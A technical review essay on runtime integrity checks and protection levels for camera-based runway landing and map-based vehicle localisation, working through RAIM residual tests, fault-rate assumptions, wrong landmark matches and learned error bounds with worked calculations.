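*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) uses 10,093 training images and 1,261 validation images from LARD, a public collection of runway approaches. The images measure roughly 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, and the runway often fills only a small part of them. The program therefore crops each image to 224 by 224 pixels around the runway, first halving the resolution as many times as needed for the runway to fit.

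For each of the four corners, the network produces a coarse grid of scores over the crop. It converts the scores into probabilities and takes the average position that they imply. This average can fall between grid cells, so the result can be more precise than the grid. Another layer outputs a standard deviation for each horizontal and vertical coordinate. For a coordinate with true value $y$, predicted value $\mu$ and stated standard deviation $\sigma$, Gaussian training of this kind minimises

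$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\sigma$$

The first term is large when $\sigma$ is too small, and the second is large when $\sigma$ is too large. The average penalty is lowest when $\sigma$ matches the network's actual errors on its training images.

A solver then fits the pose to these weighted predictions. The four corners give eight pixel coordinates, and the pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. The pixel coordinates replace the satellite ranges in RAIM's linear equation.

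With three standard networks, the mean errors were 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50 pixels, compared with 1.46, 2.50 and 10.59 pixels for the same networks with a conventional output layer. These are pixels of the reduced crop, each of which may cover several pixels of the camera image. The study also used the labels to locate the runway for cropping. A working system needs a detector for this step, and a crop around the wrong object would corrupt all four corner estimates at once.

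### How well the stated uncertainties fit

Calibration is the agreement between a model's predicted uncertainty and its actual errors. Valentin and colleagues assessed it on the smallest of the three networks. The typical predicted standard deviation was about one pixel, and the predicted probabilities were close to the observed frequencies, although the model was slightly overconfident. For safety-critical use, they suggest increasing every predicted standard deviation by about 20%, which would make the model fully calibrated on the validation set.

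A 20% error matters more in the tail than in the middle of the distribution. Suppose the true standard deviations are 1.2 times the stated ones, and the engineer has set the alarm threshold for one false alarm in 100,000 images. With two degrees of freedom, the real rate is

$$\left(10^{-5}\right)^{1/1.2^2} \approx 3.4\times10^{-4}$$

or one image in 3,000. The protection level is also too small, because it is proportional to the stated standard deviations. The paper prefers slight underconfidence on the grounds that it keeps the test sensitive to failures. In fact, overstated uncertainties make the test less sensitive, as the paper itself explains a few lines earlier. The preference is still sound for a system that calculates a protection level, since the bound grows with them.

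A year later, *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) provided evidence from real flights, using more than a million proprietary images that Airbus recorded during approaches by day and night. Studies of vision-based landing typically rely on proprietary data or on images from a single simulator, according to *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a successor to the public collection. Klushyn and colleagues left a trained keypoint network unchanged and added layers that output a two-dimensional Gaussian for each runway corner. They then adjusted the scale of the Gaussians on 5% of the images, which they had set aside for this purpose.

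The Gaussians fitted the pixel errors well, but the position uncertainties calculated from them matched the actual position errors less well. Klushyn and colleagues give two reasons. At long range, the runway covers few pixels, and the linear approximation that converts pixel errors into position errors becomes inaccurate. The calculation also treats the camera's lens parameters and mounting as exactly known, and better corner uncertainties cannot correct errors in those values. On a foggy approach to Charlotte, the network failed in several frames, and the stated uncertainties did not consistently reflect these failures. Klushyn and colleagues conclude that such uncertainties need a separate safeguard, such as integrity checks.

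### What the residual can reveal

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues check integrity with RAIM's chi-square test, rejecting the image if the residual norm $\|r\|$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$. Each of the $n$ keypoints supplies two coordinates, so a pose with $m$ unknowns leaves $2n - m$ degrees of freedom. For example, four corners and a full pose with six unknowns leave two degrees of freedom.

This version of the test is a better guide for implementation than the algorithm printed in 2025, which rejects an image when the chi-square density at the observed value is high. With two degrees of freedom, that rule would discard the best fits and keep the worst. The text of the 2025 paper describes the test correctly, as does RunwayLib's *Integrity Check*, the documentation of the accompanying code. The documentation suggests rejecting an image if a residual at least as large would occur by chance less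 than, for example, 5% of the time. That setting would discard one sound image in twenty, while the 2026 paper permits one in 100,000.

With a calibrated camera, any four image points that form a plausible runway outline are the exact image of some parallelogram in space. The test has two degrees of freedom because it checks whether that parallelogram has right angles and whether its length-to-width ratio matches the surveyed one. A single misplaced corner normally violates at least one of these conditions.

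However, the test cannot determine which corner is wrong. If any one corner is left out, the remaining three give six coordinates for six unknowns, so some pose fits them exactly. An error in any of the four corners would therefore explain a large residual equally well, and the system can only discard the whole image. With five keypoints, four remain after one is excluded, and the system can identify the faulty keypoint by checking whether the other four agree.

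Valentin and colleagues tested fault detection using an error their network had made, in which it placed the far end of a runway 184 m too close. They displaced the far end by 184 m in the predictions for the validation images and recalculated the residuals, which were clearly separated from those of the unaltered predictions. This shows that the test can detect a geometric inconsistency without the true pose. However, the experiment covered only one kind of fault, at one size, inserted artificially.

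It is also a double fault, because the far end has two corners. Four corners are too few to bound double faults in general. Keeping two corners fixed in the image constrains only four of the camera's six degrees of freedom. The camera can still move in the remaining two, which shifts the other two corners in the image. If the network's errors in those two corners exactly match such a shift, the residual is zero. A change in the runway's apparent length does not match any such shift, so it produces a nonzero residual.

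### The bounds in simulation

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues studied the protection level in a simulation that did not use a neural network. The simulated runway is 3 km long and 50 m wide, and the camera has 4,000 by 3,000 pixels and a 25 mm lens. In the basic case, the camera is 1 km before the runway and 150 m above it. Each pixel coordinate has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one pixel. The integrity budget and the permitted false-alarm rate are both 10⁻⁵. Each keypoint is faulty with a probability of 10⁻⁴, and the monitor accounts for one fault at a time.

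| Keypoints | Unknowns | Distance | Bound along the runway direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Position and orientation | 2 km | Above 700 m |
| 4 | Position only | 2 km | Below 140 m |
| 4 | Position and orientation | 1 km | Above 400 m |
| 20 | Position and orientation | 1 km | About 32 m |
| 30 | Position and orientation | 1 km | Below 26 m |

The geometry explains why the bound is as large as 400 m when the camera has only one pixel of noise. The near end of the runway spans 368 pixels at 1 km, and the far end spans 92 pixels at 4 km. With one pixel of noise at each corner, the near width determines the distance to within about 4 m, and the far width to within about 62 m (one standard deviation each). The vertical pixel positions add almost no information about distance, because small changes in height and pitch can account for them.

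The distance estimate therefore relies almost entirely on the near end, and nominal error contributes less than 20 m to the bound. But if a near corner is faulty, the test can detect the fault only from the far end. With these settings the test may miss one fault in 80, so the calculation has to allow for a visible part of about $\bar\lambda = 7.0$. Multiplying this by the slope of about 61 m gives roughly 430 m. The far end therefore determines the protection level, although an engineer interested only in accuracy might ignore it.

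By contrast, in this simulated geometry the test would miss the 184 m fault more than nine times in ten. A far end that appears 184 m too close is about 4 pixels too wide, but the part of this error visible to the test is only 3.1, well below the alarm threshold of 4.8. The fault would change the estimated distance by only less than a metre, the height by about 2.5 m and the pitch by about 0.14°. Because visibility depends on the distance, the runway and the stated uncertainties, the clear separation in the 2025 experiment does not establish a general detection rate.

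The linear approximation is also less reliable for errors this large. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues say that their bound holds only up to that approximation, and a fault that shifts the estimate by 400 m has to displace a near corner by more than a hundred pixels. If the near end appears so wide that the solver places the aircraft at 610 m instead of 1,000 m, an exact calculation of the widths gives the fault a visible part of 7.0, so the test misses it about as often as the design allows. The formula, evaluated at the wrong pose, then gives a protection level of about 360 m, which is less than the true error of 390 m. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features*, that the linear method can be overconfident in some scenarios.

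### More keypoints, or fewer unknowns

As in the three-source example, both parts of the protection level are proportional to the noise. Adding keypoints works more slowly. The nominal part falls as $n^{-1/2}$, as in any average of independent measurements. The slope falls as $n^{-1}$, because each keypoint has less influence on the pose and more of its neighbours can contradict it. The test also sums noise over more coordinates, so a fault has to be larger to stand out, and $\bar\lambda$ grows as $n^{1/4}$. Together, for large $n$,

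$$PL_{\text{nominal}} \propto n^{-1/2}, \qquad PL_{\text{fault}} \propto n^{-1}\cdot n^{1/4} = n^{-3/4}$$

The first few additional keypoints help far more than these laws suggest, because they provide new ways to check the near corners. Later keypoints help much less, and at the rate of $n^{-1/2}$, reducing 26 m to 5 m would take about 800 keypoints.

The simulated noise is low compared with that of the 2025 network. In the simulated image, the runway is about 830 pixels high, so its resolution would have to be halved at least twice to fit a crop of 224 pixels. Each crop pixel would then be at least four camera pixels wide. A standard deviation of one crop pixel would make the simulated bounds at least four times as large, or around 100 m with 30 keypoints. A larger crop or a second, closer look at each corner might avoid this, but neither paper tests either option.

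Lines are another source of redundancy. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) notes that corners leave the image or become hidden during the final approach, so methods based only on keypoints lose redundancy or fail entirely. It trains a network to find runway lines as well, but leaves the effect on pose accuracy to later work. RunwayLib already accepts lines, and in its example two runway edges raise the degrees of freedom from two to eight. The expected total is six, because a straight line in an image has only two independent parameters. An engineer should resolve this discrepancy before setting a threshold, because an excessive count makes the test too lenient.

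Taking the orientation from another instrument reduces the error bounds more than adding a few keypoints does. At 2 km, the bound along the runway falls from over 700 m to under 140 m. The sideways and vertical bounds, which are between 24 and 52 m when the full pose is estimated, fall to about 2.5 m and 6 m. With three unknowns instead of six, four corners leave five degrees of freedom, enough to attribute a single fault and to monitor pairs of faults. The Airbus system can take its orientation from the aircraft's inertial reference system. It then needs only two well-placed corners to compute a position, although two corners leave little redundancy for checking it.

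The simulation treats this externally supplied orientation as exact. But one pixel in its camera corresponds to less than 0.008°, so a pitch error of 0.1° moves every corner by about 13 pixels. The position-only bounds are therefore valid only if the orientation is extremely accurate. Otherwise, the calculation must account for error in the orientation and for a possible fault in the instrument that supplies it.

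### The missing fault rate

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues say that no calibrated fault model exists for the keypoint predictions of neural networks. They assume a fault probability of 10⁻⁴ per keypoint and leave its measurement to future work. They also assume that keypoints fail independently, so the probability that both keypoints in a given pair are faulty is about 10⁻⁸.

The published data cannot confirm the assumed fault rate. Even if none of the 2025 study's 1,261 validation images contained a fault, that would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than one image in 420 is faulty. With four corners per image, the assumed rate implies one faulty image in 2,500, and engineers would need about 7,500 independent images without a fault to support that figure. The Airbus test set has around 100,000 images, but they are not independent because they come from continuous landing sequences,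 and Klushyn and colleagues do not report how many keypoints were faulty.

If the true rate were 10⁻³, the four-corner bound at 1 km would rise only from about 440 m to about 510 m. The effect on larger sets of keypoints is more serious. The probability of exactly two faults among $n$ keypoints is

$$\binom{n}{2}\,p^2\,(1-p)^{n-2}$$

With $p = 10^{-3}$, this probability is 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ for four keypoints, just under 10⁻⁵ for five and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for six. With six or more keypoints, double faults alone exceed the integrity budget, so a monitor that considers only single faults has no finite protection level. At the assumed rate of 10⁻⁴, this happens only with 46 or more keypoints. Adding keypoints therefore shrinks the protection level only up to a limit, which depends on a fault rate that nobody has measured.

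Adding pairs of faults to the list restores a finite bound, as it did for the car's three sources, but a full pose then requires at least five keypoints. Including pairs also makes the simulated bounds larger, though the increase shrinks as more keypoints are added.

Independence is the weaker of the two assumptions. The 2025 paper describes misplacing the far end of the runway as a common failure mode, and that mistake displaces two corners together. If each corner still has a fault rate of 10⁻⁴, but one fault in ten comes from misplacing a whole end, then each end fails as a unit in 10⁻⁵ of images. With two ends, double faults occur at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, more than 300 times the rate under independence and twice the integrity budget.

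The natural remedy is to add a separate fault hypothesis for each end of the runway, with its own prior probability. Four corners are not enough to do this for a full pose, because excluding one end leaves only two. More keypoints elsewhere on the runway would help, as would an accurate orientation from another source. The article *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications* makes the general point that cameras bring new failure modes, each of which needs a suitable share of the permitted risk.

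### Errors shared by the whole image

An error that affects every keypoint can escape the test, even when the list of faults is long, because it can look like a change of pose. If every corner is 5 pixels too far to the left, turning the simulated camera by 0.04° produces almost the same image, so the solver reports a slightly different heading and detects no inconsistency. A bent camera mount or a lens calibration error could cause such a shift, as could a systematic bias in the network, such as placing every corner slightly inside the painted edge on one side.

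Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their test weakens as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it cannot detect a fault if they are perfectly correlated. This is true when the full pose is estimated, because a turn of the camera can account for a shift shared by all the corners. If the orientation comes from another source, a turn can no longer account for the shift. Sideways movement can account for only part of it, because it would move the near corners four times as far in the image as the far ones. In the simulated geometry, a 5-pixel shift would then move the estimated position by about 0.8 m, and a test with the same false-alarm rate would miss it about half the time. A common error in the outside orientation would look the same, so the two sources would also need independent calibration.

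Weaker correlation limits the benefit of additional keypoints. If any two keypoint errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

For $\rho = 0.1$, this never falls below $0.32\,\sigma$, the value ten independent keypoints would give. The law $PL \propto n^{-1/2}$ therefore stops applying to the part of the pose that resembles the shared error. The covariance matrix could include known correlations, but neither Stanford paper measures them, and they may well change with the weather, since glare or fog would probably affect neighbouring keypoints together.

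The worst shared error occurs when the network marks all four corners of the wrong runway. Some Airbus images show up to three runways. If the network marks a parallel runway with the same dimensions, the corners fit the surveyed shape perfectly, but the estimated aircraft position is off by the distance between the runways. No test of the shape can detect this error, but a rough satellite or inertial position can if its own error is smaller than that distance.

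### From runways to roads

The same geometry applies wherever a car sees several landmarks with surveyed coordinates, and it gives tighter bounds because road landmarks are closer. A camera image depends only on the proportions of a scene, so shrinking the runway and all distances by a factor of forty leaves every pixel unchanged and divides every position bound by forty. Thirty keypoints along a 75 m strip that begins 25 m ahead of the car would bound the longitudinal error at about 0.65 m. This is within Reid and colleagues' freeway limit of 1.40 m but not their city-street limit of 0.29 m. The 0.65 m figure assumes the simulation's narrow-angle lens, one pixel of noise, independent faults and a budget of 10⁻⁵ per image.

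Roads have no fixed list of keypoints like the four corners of a runway, where both the arrangement of the corners and the identity of the runway are known. The visible landmarks change from second to second, trucks hide some, and construction crews move others after the survey. Each landmark that appears or disappears changes the number of degrees of freedom, so the threshold and the protection level have to be recalculated each time. The nearest landmarks contribute most to the position estimate but are also the first to leave the image.

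According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), consistency tests tend to be highly application-specific and require domain expertise. In *Integrity of Visual Navigation* (2022), Zhu, Meurer and Günther regarded the lack of a mature integrity framework as an obstacle to camera positioning in autonomous driving. The runway papers provide much of the algebra for such a framework. To adapt it for roads, engineers would have to measure how often a particular network misplaces a landmark and how often it misplaces several together. To identify a faulty landmark when estimating its full pose from one image, the car would also need at least five well-spread landmarks in view.

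## Protection levels for vehicles located by camera, lidar and map

To locate itself against a map, a car starts from a rough position, usually its last estimate carried forward with wheel and inertial sensors. It then predicts what the camera or lidar should detect, compares the prediction with the measurement, and shifts the estimate until the two agree. To do this, many systems extract landmarks such as poles, sign corners or textured points, match each one to an entry in the map, and fit the pose to the matched pairs by least squares. Other systems feed the whole image and a rendered view of the map to a neural network, which outputs a correction to the pose without producing a list of matches. In visual place recognition, the system searches a database of earlier images for the one most like the current view and adopts the position stored with it.

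A car that locates itself by landmarks must identify the ones it sees, and it can misidentify them even when it measures each one accurately.

### Faults that come from the map

If a lidar measures the distance to a pole to within a few centimetres but the software matches it to the neighbouring pole in the map, the position error can be as large as the gap between the two poles. Repeated structures make such mistakes more likely. *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization* (Gupta and Gao, 2021) gives the example of identical windows along a wall. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* lists repetitive geometry among the hazards of road tunnels, where no satellite position is available to resolve the ambiguity.

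An outdated map causes a different kind of fault, one tied to a place. If a crew moves a sign, every car that passes has the same fault until someone updates the map, and more measurements do not average it out. Suppose one landmark in 10,000 has moved since the survey and a car uses ten at a time. Then one of the ten is wrong at about one place in a thousand. If landmarks moved independently, two would be wrong at about 4.5 places in ten million, which is more than four times the budget of 10⁻⁷ from the three-source example. Roadworks usually move several landmarks at once, so the real figure is probably much higher.

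Moving objects can also be mistaken for fixed ones. Features on the side of a slow truck agree with each other, and if they outnumber the features on the buildings behind it, the building features look like the outliers. Parked cars can also cause errors, because a mapping vehicle may record them as part of the street.

As with the runway corners, the residual test exposes these faults only if enough sound landmarks contradict the faulty ones.

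### Wrong matches in the integrity budget

The risk of a wrong match depends on how far apart the landmarks are and how well the car can predict where they should appear. Take a guardrail with a post every 2 m. The system assigns each observed post to the nearest predicted one, so it makes a mistake when the observed and predicted positions differ by more than half the spacing $d$. If this difference is Gaussian with a standard deviation of $s$, the probability of a mistake is

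$$P(\text{wrong match}) = 2\,Q\!\left(\frac{d}{2s}\right)$$

This is about 6 × 10⁻⁷ for $s = 0.20$ m and about 9 × 10⁻⁴ for $s = 0.30$ m, some 1,500 times as much. A negligible risk can therefore become a dominant one when the prediction gets modestly less accurate, for example because the wheels slip on a wet road.

If the measurement of a single post is wrong, the system mismatches only that post, and that match is inconsistent with the others. But if the predicted position of the car is wrong by more than a metre, the system matches every post to its neighbour on the map. Because the posts are evenly spaced, these matches fit the map as well as the correct ones, so the residual is small even though the car is 2 m from where the system places it.

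RAIM can treat the first case as a single fault with its own prior probability. The second case makes all the measurements faulty at once, so no list of fault hypotheses can cover it. A safe way to account for it is to charge its whole probability to the budget:

$$P(\text{large error, no alarm}) \le P(\text{large error, no alarm} \mid \text{all matches right}) + P(\text{some match wrong})$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary RAIM calculation. If the second term may use half of a 10⁻⁷ budget, $d/2s$ must be at least 5.45, so landmarks that the system could confuse must be at least 10.9 standard deviations apart. For $s = 0.20$ m, that is 2.2 m, and the guardrail posts are slightly too close together. The system could ignore the posts and use only isolated landmarks, but this reduces the redundancy that the residual test needs. It could also use a sign or a gap in the rail to break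 the regular pattern.

Researchers worked on this problem before learned localisation became common. According to Gupta and Gao, Joerger and colleagues quantified the integrity risk of lidar navigation by analysing failures in extracting features and matching them to the map, and Zhu and colleagues bounded the risk that wrong feature matches cause in camera navigation. Neither method produces a protection level, and because both need explicit matches, they do not apply directly to a network that compares a whole image with a map.

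*Beyond Dead Reckoning*, which proposes tracking vehicles through tunnels with cameras and optical fibre, recommends keeping several competing matches when the evidence is ambiguous. The protection level then has to cover every position that remains plausible, which for the guardrail would add about 2 m. This would often make the position unavailable, but the protection level would accurately reflect the uncertainty in the car's position.

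### RAIM for a drone's stereo camera

*Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (Li and Waslander, 2019) adapts RAIM to localisation against a map of image features. The system was a small drone with a stereo camera, and it ran ORB-SLAM2, a conventional program rather than a neural network. Each feature supplies three measurements: its horizontal position in the left image, its vertical position in that image, and its shift between the left and right images, from which the program calculates distance. With $N$ features and a pose with six unknowns, the residual has $3N - 6$ degrees of freedom.

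Two satellites rarely fail together, but Li and Waslander note that more than 10% of visual features are often outliers. They therefore remove outliers before calculating a bound. If the measurements fail a chi-square test, the program removes the feature that contributes most to the residual, lowers the threshold to match the remaining number of measurements, and tests again. It repeats these steps until the measurements pass or too few features remain, in which case it marks the position as unsafe.

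The calculation then assumes that at most one faulty feature has survived, but the paper gives no probability for this. If 100 features remain and the probability of two or more surviving outliers must stay below 10⁻⁷, each feature can have a probability of at most about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ of being an outlier. If 10% of the features were outliers to begin with, the cleaning step can miss at most about one outlier in 22,000. Outliers that are only slightly too large are the hardest to catch.

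In the notation of the three-source example, their protection level for one direction is

$$PL = \bar{g}\,\tau + 3\sigma$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the steepest slope of any single feature, $\tau$ the alarm threshold and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the position estimate. The original formula uses $\bar\lambda$, the fault size that the test misses with a chosen small probability, where this one uses $\tau$. The effect depends on the number of features. With four features and the paper's false-alarm rate of 5%, the test misses a fault of size $\tau$ about one time in four. With 100 features, $\tau$ is 18.3, and the test catches 999 in 1,000 faults with a visible part of only 11.7, so the formula allows for a fault about 1.6 times as large as it needs to. The noise term covers three standard deviations, or 99.7% of Gaussian errors. The result is an approximate upper bound, as Li and Waslander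 call it, without a stated integrity risk.

The protection level was tested on five flights through a machine hall from the public EuRoC dataset, with a laser tracker supplying the true position. The test used a map built from the true poses and compared the protection level with the three-sigma bound that is common in robotics. With the program's default noise of one pixel, the three-sigma bound contained the error along the first axis in only 22% to 54% of the frames, depending on the flight. The protection level contained it in about 95% of the frames on four flights and 85% on the fifth. Raising the assumed noise to 1.5 or 2 pixels increased the protection level's share to nearly 100% on four flights and about 95% on the fifth. The three-sigma bound also improved but still contained the error in far fewer frames.

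The protection level was clearly more reliable than the three-sigma bound, but the comparison does not show that the protection level's fault model is correct. A valid three-sigma bound should hold in 99.7% of frames, and this one held in only 22% to 54%. If the errors were zero-mean and Gaussian, they must have been between four and eleven times as large as stated. Occasional outliers cannot explain such large errors in so many frames, so the nominal error model must have been badly wrong. The protection level's extra margin for one faulty feature happened to cover much of this shortfall.

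Li and Waslander also score the bounds with a measure that penalises failures more heavily than looseness. The protection level scores better on every flight. Two flights have identical scores on all three axes in the two-pixel case, which is probably a copying error.

In the flight with the worst coverage, the root-mean-square position error was 0.032 m against the laser tracker. Li and Waslander suspected errors in the map, so they rebuilt it with ORB-SLAM2 and measured the position against ORB-SLAM2's own trajectory. The error fell to 0.011 m. The map and this trajectory share the same map errors, which cancel out in the comparison, so about two thirds of the original error probably came from the map. A residual test may not detect such a map fault, because features in a distorted part of a map can still agree with each other.

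### A bound from a network that checks the position

Gupta and Gao, at Stanford, bound the position error with neural networks instead of a list of faults. Their method takes a camera image, a map made of lidar points, and a position estimate from any source, and it estimates the error in that position.

The program first renders a depth image of the map as the camera would see it from the estimated pose, leaving out points hidden by nearer surfaces. A network based on an earlier design, CMRNet, compares this image with the camera image and outputs the difference in position and orientation between the estimated and true poses. A second network of similar structure outputs the uncertainty of the position difference as three standard deviations and three correlations.

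On its own, this uncertainty is overconfident, because it reflects only the kind of noise that occurred in training. Gupta and Gao therefore ask the network the same question 24 times. They displace the estimated pose at random, by up to 1 m in each direction and 5° about each axis, and run the network on each displaced pose. The program knows the displacement $t_i$ exactly. If the network estimates an error of $e_i$ at the displaced position, the error of the original estimate should be

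$$\epsilon_i = e_i - t_i$$

once both are in the same coordinate frame. A perfect network would give the same $\epsilon_i$ every time. If the 24 answers are far apart, either the network is unreliable on this image or the surroundings are ambiguous.

The program then gives little weight to answers that lie far from the rest. It measures how far each answer is from the median, divides this by the median of all such distances to get a score $Z_i$, and sets the weight to

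$$w_i = \frac{e^{-0.6745\,Z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-0.6745\,Z_j}}$$

It does this separately for the lateral, longitudinal and vertical directions, since a building edge may fix the position in one direction and not in another. The weighted answers form a Gaussian mixture, a sum of 24 bell curves:

$$p(\epsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{24} w_i\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(\epsilon_i,\ \sigma_i^2\right)$$

Each curve is centred on one answer. Its width is the $\sigma_i$ that the second network predicts, increased to allow for errors in the estimated rotation. For a permitted risk of 1%, the program finds the two points that cut off 0.5% of the mixture at each end. The protection level is the distance from zero to the farther point. It is large when the answers differ widely, when the predicted uncertainties are large, or when the answers consistently indicate a large position error.

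### What the test drive showed

The images come from KITTI, a public dataset recorded on drives around Karlsruhe, Germany. Gupta and Gao trained the networks on 11,455 images from six drives and tested them on 4,441 images from a seventh. They set the permitted risk to 0.01 and took the alert limits from Reid and colleagues' figures for mid-size cars: 0.85 m lateral, 1.50 m longitudinal and 1.47 m vertical. In the table below, the gap is the average amount by which the bound exceeds the true error, over cases where the bound holds and is below the alert limit. A failure is any image in which the error exceeds the bound.

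| Method | Lateral gap, failures | Longitudinal gap, failures | Vertical gap, failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's stated uncertainty alone | 0.42 m, 5% | 0.64 m, 5% | 0.30 m, 2% |
| 24 answers, equal weights | 0.51 m, 1% | 0.82 m, 1% | 0.43 m, under 1% |
| 24 answers, outliers weighted down | 0.49 m, 1% | 0.77 m, 1% | 0.38 m, under 1% |

Repeated queries reduced lateral and longitudinal failures to a fifth, but loosened the bounds by 7 cm and 13 cm respectively. In a larger sample of 15,000 combinations of image and estimated pose, the bounds also held about 99% of the time. Many of the failures occurred when the protection level was above the alert limit, so the system would already have withdrawn the position.

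The bounds are too loose for a city street. The average lateral gap of 0.49 m alone exceeds the 0.29 m that Reid and colleagues' geometry allows there. The test used freeway limits on an urban drive, yet the monitor still often rejected usable positions. Gupta and Gao report a lateral false-alarm figure of 0.47, which they describe as a shortcoming. Their formula weights false and true alarms by how common tolerable and intolerable errors are, so the figure does not mean that the monitor rejected 47% of good positions.

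A risk of 0.01 is also 100,000 times the budget of 10⁻⁷ in the three-source example. Gupta and Gao tried stricter settings, but either the failure rate did not fall accordingly or the bounds and false alarms grew considerably. They suggest that their uncertainty estimate is not accurate at smaller risks, which is consistent with its use of only 24 answers. With equal weights, each answer represents about 4% of the distribution, so the answers alone contain no information about events that happen once in a thousand images. For events this rare, the bound depends on the Gaussian tails that the second network outputs.

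### A guarantee or another prediction

A RAIM protection level can be proved from assumptions about nominal errors and faults. Gupta and Gao give no such proof for their bound, which holds if the networks' errors on new images resemble those on the development images. The bound is therefore better described as a prediction by another learned component, and the evidence for it is its success rate on one drive.

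That drive was favourable in two respects. First, the position errors came from displacing the true pose by up to 2 m and 10°, as in training. A localisation system in use can make larger errors, and the networks were not trained or tested on them. Second, the map was built from lidar scans recorded on the same drive, so the signs and even the parked cars were where the map showed them, and the test did not include an outdated map.

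The repeated queries help only when they produce different results. If the lane lines have moved since the survey, all 24 queries can give the same wrong correction. Gupta and Gao expect repeated structures to make the results differ, which is plausible, but the weighting can then discard the differences that would have indicated a problem.

An estimate might be 2 m too far forward on a street with identical arches every 3 m. If the network aligns each displaced pose with the nearest arch and the 24 poses are evenly spread, 18 of them are closer to the wrong alignment and imply that the estimate is 1 m too far back. The other six give the correct answer. The two groups are 3 m apart, so if the median distance from the median is 0.10 m, the correct answers have a score of 30 and a relative weight of about 10⁻⁹. With a stated standard deviation of 0.15 m for each answer, the protection level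 is about 1.4 m, which is below the alert limit of 1.50 m although the true error is 2 m. With equal weights, the protection level would be about 2.3 m, and the system would correctly withdraw the position.

The weighting tightened the bounds by only 2 to 5 cm on the test drive. Equal weights seem better for a safety monitor, at least until someone tests the method among repeated structures.

A learned monitor can also accept or reject a location match instead of bounding its error. *Improving Visual Place Recognition Based Robot Navigation By Verifying Localization Estimates* (Claxton, Malone and colleagues, 2024) trains a small network to predict whether a match between the current image and a stored one is within tolerance, 0.5 m indoors and 1 m outdoors. The network receives 192 statistics about the match, and its training penalises wrongly accepted matches more heavily than wrongly rejected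 ones. On a wheeled robot that had to detect when it had reached a goal, the monitor reduced the average stopping error from about 9.8 m to 3.1 m and raised the success rate from about 41% to 55%.

In a second experiment, the robot selected the best match that the monitor had accepted over the last 1.5 m of travel and used its odometer to calculate its current position from it. About 99% of these positions were within tolerance, compared with 97% without the monitor. The robot used its true position to follow its reference route closely, and Claxton and colleagues expect the monitor to be less precise when the robot strays sideways. Their monitor and the Stanford bound both improve on an unchecked network, but are still wrong about 1% of the time in fairly easy conditions.

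### Systems that combine several sensors

Fused systems that aim for much smaller risks use fault hypotheses, as RAIM does. *IM-GIV* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines satellite signals, inertial sensors and conventional visual feature tracking. It assumes fault probabilities of 10⁻⁵ for a single satellite, 10⁻³ for the inertial unit and 10⁻⁴ for the camera, and that the three fail independently. With an integrity budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour, it calculates a separate bound for each of six cases: no fault, one faulty sensor, or faults in both the inertial unit and one other sensor.

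Tian and colleagues ran the system on a public dataset recorded at a sports field and deliberately added faults, such as a 15 m error in the range to one satellite or a 5-pixel error in every visual measurement. The average position error was about 0.65 m, and the average bounds ranged from 2.76 m to 5.49 m across the six cases. All six averages were below the alert limit of 6 m, so they report an availability of 100%. During operation, it is unknown which fault has occurred, so the system has to use the largest bound. The margin is large partly because the formula adds up the variances that each sensor would give alone, although a well-weighted combination is more accurate than any single sensor.

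The margin in the budget is smaller than it appears. Tian and colleagues leave out simultaneous satellite and camera faults because their probability is only 10⁻⁹, but that figure is for a single satellite. With 20 in view, the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁸, a fifth of the budget. If even one camera fault in a hundred coincided with a satellite fault, for instance at a tunnel entrance, the probability would be 10⁻⁶, ten times the budget.

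The sports field had an open view of the sky. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* tests satellite and inertial positioning, without a camera or lidar, on two drives in Hong Kong.

| System and test | Average horizontal bound | Alert limit | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, inertial and vision, sports field | 2.76–5.49 m | 6 m | 100% |
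| Satellite and inertial, 22 km road drive | 12.9 m | 15 m | 88% |
| Satellite and inertial, among tall buildings | 26.0 m | 15 m | 21% |

Buildings blocked nearly 70% of the sky on the second drive, and the system could use an average of about 12 of the roughly 35 satellites above the minimum elevation. A satellite-only monitor, with a somewhat different risk model, had average bounds of 43 m and 193 m on the two drives and was never available with a 15 m limit. Inertial sensors therefore help a great deal, but the bounds are still many times too large for lane keeping. Availability also depends strongly on the chosen limit. On the road drive, it rose from 3.5% at 10 m to 99% at 20 m.

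None of these fused systems contains a learned localiser. Gupta and Gao's networks locate a car on public roads, but their bound works only down to a risk of 0.01. Adding a camera or lidar network to a fused system could in principle provide the lane-level accuracy that the satellite systems lack, while the fused calculation would provide the network's missing fault hypotheses. This would require measuring the network's fault rate instead of assuming a value, such as the 10⁻⁴ for vision.

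Fused systems also keep using past measurements, so a fault can outlast the measurement that caused it. The Hong Kong system keeps 15 seconds of data. If a satellite fault began five seconds ago, removing only the current measurement leaves earlier faulty ones in the estimate that is supposed to be clean, and the separation between the two estimates is too small. In one test, a range error that grew by 2 m per second never triggered the separation test, although the protection level still covered the position error. A wrong landmark match would persist in the same way, and the car would then use the shifted position to predict where the next landmark should be.

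### When two estimates share measurements

Many systems compare two position estimates and treat agreement as evidence that both are right. The Hong Kong system warns when its fused position differs from a satellite-only position by more than 25 m. Because both estimates use the same satellite signals, *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM* classes the comparison as an auxiliary check and does not use it to calculate the protection level.

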